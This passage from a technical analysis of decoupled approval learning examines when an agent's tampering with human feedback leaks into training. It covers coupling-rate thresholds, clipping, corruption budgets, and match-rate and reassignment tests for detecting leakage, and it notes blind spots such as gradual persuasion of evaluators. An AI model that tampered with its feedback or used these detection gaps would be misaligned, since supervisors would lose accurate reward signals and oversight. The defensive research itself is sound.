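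*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) uses the same kind of inequality for a different purpose, to bound how far a wrong model of the environment can distort an estimated return. The bound is the range of possible returns multiplied by a total variation distance.

The bound is conservative, because D could be large without any leakage if the agent copied only harmless actions. With more than two actions, however, preserving the ranking does not guarantee that every expected step raises approval. A leak just inside the bound can inflate the rating of a rare, excellent action so much that a common, fairly good action looks worse than average. Training then moves away from the common action too soon.

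If corruption also depends on the query, the leak has a second part, which is the average difference in corruption between the two queries when the executed action is the same. Reducing the correlation does not remove this part.

### Smooth updates and a sudden change of policy

The expected update in the copying model, p(1 − p) × (1 − 10ρ), changes smoothly with the coupling rate ρ. At p = 0.5, it is +0.0025 for ρ = 0.099 and −0.0025 for ρ = 0.101. But training leads to a policy that always chooses the desired action at the first coupling rate and one that always tampers at the second.

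Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that, in reinforcement learning generally, the best achievable value changes continuously with the rewards, but the best action can switch abruptly. If no reward changes by more than x, the best achievable value changes by at most x/(1 − γ), which is x for a myopic agent. But when two actions tie, an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can make either one the only best choice. In decoupled approval, leaked corruption acts as the change in reward, and the two actions tie at ρ = 0.1.

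Xu also shows that an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for varying its choices, removes the jump but makes the policy more random. In the running example, a bonus with weight τ leads training to a tampering probability of 1/(1 + e^((1 − 10ρ)/τ)):

| Coupling rate ρ | Tampering with a small bonus (τ = 0.1) | Tampering with a large bonus (τ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 27% |
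| 0.09 | 27% | 45% |
| 0.11 | 73% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 99.995% | 88% |

The large bonus makes the change gradual, but the agent then tampers on 12% of steps even without leakage. A short training run also makes the change look gradual. At ρ = 0.099, the policy moves towards the desired action at only 1% of its normal speed, so it may not have converged when training ends.

### No correlation is safe for every size of corruption

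The earlier condition for ordinary approval learning to fail comes from Proposition A1 in Uesato and colleagues. In that proposition, a single state has corruption L, and another action's probability of reaching that state is higher than the desired action's by d. Ordinary approval learning fails once L exceeds the approval gap divided by d.

The same construction works when the queried and executed actions are only partly correlated. In the copying model the leak is ρ × d × L, so training favors the other action when

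L > approval gap / (ρ × d).

With a gap of 1, d = 0.5 and ρ = 0.001, this happens when L exceeds 2,000. No positive coupling rate ρ is safe for every finite corruption L, but a designer who knows the largest possible corruption can choose a safe one.

In the 3D experiments by Uesato and colleagues, tampering gave standard agents returns roughly 300 times those of agents with secure rewards. These returns are summed over whole episodes, so the ratio doesn't directly measure corruption per step. But if one act of tampering were worth 300 times the approval gap, the coupling rate would have to stay below about 0.3%.

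### How little dependence is enough

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For two equally likely actions, it is 0 if the query and the executed action are independent and 1 if they are always the same. At ρ = 0.1 they match on 55% of steps, and the mutual information is

1 + 0.55 × log₂ 0.55 + 0.45 × log₂ 0.45 ≈ 0.007 bits.

This tiny dependence is enough to cancel the supervisor's whole preference in the running example. If the agent chooses one action 99% of the time, ρ = 0.1 corresponds to about 0.0025 bits, but the threshold is the same.

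Mutual information also overstates how quickly the danger shrinks as ρ falls. For small ρ, it falls with the square of ρ, while leakage falls in proportion to ρ. Reducing ρ from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the mutual information a hundredfold, to about 0.00007 bits, but cuts the leakage only tenfold. If tampering could add 100 to the feedback, this smaller dependence would again cancel the supervisor's preference.

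### Clipping the feedback

Designers can tolerate more correlation if they limit the size of the corruption. The simplest way is clipping, which replaces feedback outside a chosen range with the nearest limit. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) mentions clipping for bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly picks an action and sees only that action's reward. If uncorrupted observations always lie between −2 and 2, clipping to that range limits the corruption in any round to at most 4.

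The benefit of clipping depends on where the limits are. For the running example at p = 0.5, the table gives the coupling rate below which training still favors the desired action. The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that maps any rating to a value between 0 and 1, and here a rating of 0 maps to 0.5.

| Treatment of the feedback | Tolerable coupling rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| Clipping at one standard deviation either side of the running mean | 0.05 |
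| Sigmoid | 0.30 |
| Clipping at fixed limits of 0 and 1 | 1 |

Limits based on the running mean make the problem worse, because tampering moves them. They end up at about 0.5 and 10.5. Clipping then raises an honest 0 to 0.5, which halves the difference between honest ratings, and it removes very little of the corruption.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared similar treatments in reinforcement learning from human feedback by training a small language model, Gemma2-2B, against a learned reward model and checking whether its answers actually improved. A fixed ceiling on the reward reduced reward hacking. Clipping at one standard deviation around the running mean did not prevent it, and the trained model won 0% of length-adjusted comparisons with its starting version on one benchmark. The model trained with the best treatment, a sigmoid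 of the difference between the answer's reward and a reference answer's, won 71%. These models exploited flaws in the reward model instead of tampering with feedback, so the results support the calculation only by analogy.

The fixed limits work so well in the table because the honest ratings span exactly the full range. If the true approvals were 0.6 and 0.5, clipping at 0 and 1 would raise the tolerable coupling rate from 0.01 to about 0.11 at p = 0.5.

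Clipping also loses information when tampering is common, because every inflated rating ends up at the same limit and the ratings no longer show differences between queries. If the agent tampers on 90% of steps, the sigmoid in the running example tolerates a coupling rate of only 0.08, which is lower than if the ratings were left untransformed.

Limits that are too narrow distort ratings even without tampering. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) discusses agents that learned Atari games from clipped rewards, which in most of the games led them to maximize how often they received rewards instead of the total. Clipping approval can cause the same problem. Suppose nine out of ten supervisors rate an action 2 and the tenth, who has noticed a serious danger, rates it −20. The average is −0.2, below that of an action everyone rates 0. With ratings clipped between −1 and 1,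 the dangerous action averages 0.8 and training favors it.

### Guarantees based on a corruption budget

Another approach limits the total amount of corruption. Ni and Lai study a learner that receives one label per episode, which records whether it behaved better than a fixed reference. An adversary sees each honest label and may flip up to C of them over K episodes. The learner knows an upper limit on C. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons that involve poorly understood features of the reward, where a false label would do the most damage.

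They prove a limit on regret, the learner's total shortfall compared with the best policy. One part of the limit grows with the square root of K and another in proportion to C. In simulations with known environment dynamics, 6,000 episodes and 20 flipped labels, average regret was 2,600–2,700 with the weighting and 5,400–5,500 without it. When they tested a learner that ignored corruption, with 80 flipped labels (only 1.3% of the total), its set of plausible reward functions excluded the true one in all ten trials.

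A budget lets the adversary choose which labels to corrupt but limits how many, whereas decoupled approval tolerates corruption of any size on every step, provided it is the same for every query. In the running example, an undecided agent adds about 5,000 points of corruption in 1,000 steps. A guarantee based on total corruption would be useless in this case, but all of the corruption cancels on average if the queried and executed actions are drawn independently.

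Di and Gu describe how much an adversary gains from choosing its targets. A "weak" adversary fixes the corruption for every action before the learner draws one, while a "strong" adversary sees the draw first. Learning algorithms often divide a reward by the probability of the action, so one unit of corruption on an action with a probability of 1% counts as 100 units. A weak adversary gains nothing from this on average, because the learner draws that action only 1% of the time. A strong adversary can save its corruption budget for the rounds when the learner draws that action. Leakage gives a tampering agent part of the same advantage, because its corruption then falls more often on some queries than on others.

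A corruption budget doesn't suit an agent that learns to tamper. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) proves that in its setting an adversary can force regret that grows in proportion to the budget. If an agent tampers on a fixed share of steps, the budget must grow with the length of training, so the average regret per step need not shrink. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) assumes instead that a fixed fraction of the samples is corrupt, which is natural for a dataset collected in advance, but a tampering agent can raise that fraction as it learns. A budget would be more realistic if an independent check limited tampering to a known number of incidents.

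### Counting how often the two actions match

A developer can test for correlated draws without collecting any ratings. For each state and policy version, the procedure is:

1. Record the query, the executed action and the policy's probability for each action.
2. Calculate the match rate that independent draws would give, M = Σ π(k | s)².
3. Compare M with the observed match rate. In the copying model, the estimated coupling rate is (observed rate − M)/(1 − M).

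For an 80% chance of detecting a coupling rate of ρ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of pairs needed is approximately

7.85 × M / [ρ² × (1 − M)].

For two actions and ρ = 0.1, this gives:

| Policy's probabilities | Match rate if independent | Match rate at ρ = 0.1 | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 55% | about 800 |
| 90% and 10% | 82% | 83.8% | about 3,600 |
| 99% and 1% | 98.02% | 98.22% | about 39,000 |

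The test needs many more pairs when the policy strongly favors one action, because nearly all pairs match even without correlation. Counting only the pairs in which both actions are the rare one requires far fewer. In 2,750 pairs from the 99% policy, two or more such pairs would appear about 3% of the time if the actions were independent and 80% of the time at ρ = 0.1. This version detects only positive correlation.

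A developer should choose the sample size based on the largest corruption they want to guard against. If tampering could add 100 instead of 10, the test would have to detect ρ = 0.01, which takes a hundred times as many pairs. Even if the test passed, with exactly half of 800 pairs from an undecided policy matching, the coupling rate could still be as high as about 0.07.

Pooling different policy versions can produce a false alarm, such as the apparent coupling rate of 0.81 in the earlier example with two training phases. Pooling states can also hide a real problem if a positive correlation in one state offsets a negative one in another.

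Language models rarely encounter the same state twice, so a developer can't estimate a separate match rate for each state. They can instead take each step's own M, subtract 1 if the actions match, and average the results over all steps. The average should be close to zero if the actions are independent. The developer must compute M from the same probabilities the update uses. For example, if the update doesn't condition on a hidden context, the test shouldn't either, or it won't detect the correlation that the context creates.

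For long texts, M is almost zero, so even one exact match is suspicious. If 300 pairs contain no match, the rate of exact copying is probably below 1%. But two texts can be closely related without being identical, so the developer should also categorize them, for example by whether they use a particular tool, and compare how often the categories match.

Match rates can miss other kinds of dependence. Suppose the agent has three equally likely actions, arranged in a circle. It executes the queried action a third of the time and the next action around the circle two thirds of the time. The match rate is one third, just as under independence, but D is 2/3. Comparing the frequency of each pair of queried and executed actions with the frequency expected under independence would reveal the dependence.

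### Reassigning the executed action

The match test does not show whether the evaluator rates queries differently after seeing what the agent did, or whether tampering favors particular queries. Both can happen even when the queried and executed actions are drawn independently. To test for them, a developer can choose the executed action at random and check whether it changes the evaluator's preference between queries.

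The developer starts from a saved state and selects two possible queries and two possible actions to execute. In each trial, they randomly pick one of each, execute the action in a copy of the environment, and have an evaluator rate the query with the information evaluators normally have. For each executed action, they calculate the gap between the two queries' average ratings, then compare the two gaps. If the executed action shifts every rating equally, the gaps are the same. In the earlier example of one-sided contrast, the plain answer's lead over the showy one would be 1 after a plain answer is executed and −2 after a showy one.

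If the ratings are split equally among the four combinations and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, about 126 ratings in total give an 80% chance of detecting a change of 1 in the gap, again with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a change of 0.2 takes about 3,100 ratings.

A third group of evaluators should rate the same queries without learning what the agent did. Their ratings would reveal distortions that are the same whichever action the agent executed. For instance, the even contrast described earlier would give the plain answer a lead of 1.5 in either case, compared with 1 in the third group.

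To find the source of an effect, the developer can repeat the test but show the evaluator only a record of the executed action, without carrying it out. If the gap still changes, the evaluator is responding to the record. If the gap changes only when the action is carried out, the cause is more likely to be a change in the environment or in the stored ratings. Evaluators must not use these false records to make decisions about the live system.

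The test covers only the executed actions the developer thinks to include, so it can't detect a form of tampering that the agent discovers later. It may also miss gradual persuasion, because an evaluator whose standards shifted over several weeks would apply the new standards in every group. Including evaluators who have never worked with the agent would help detect such a shift.
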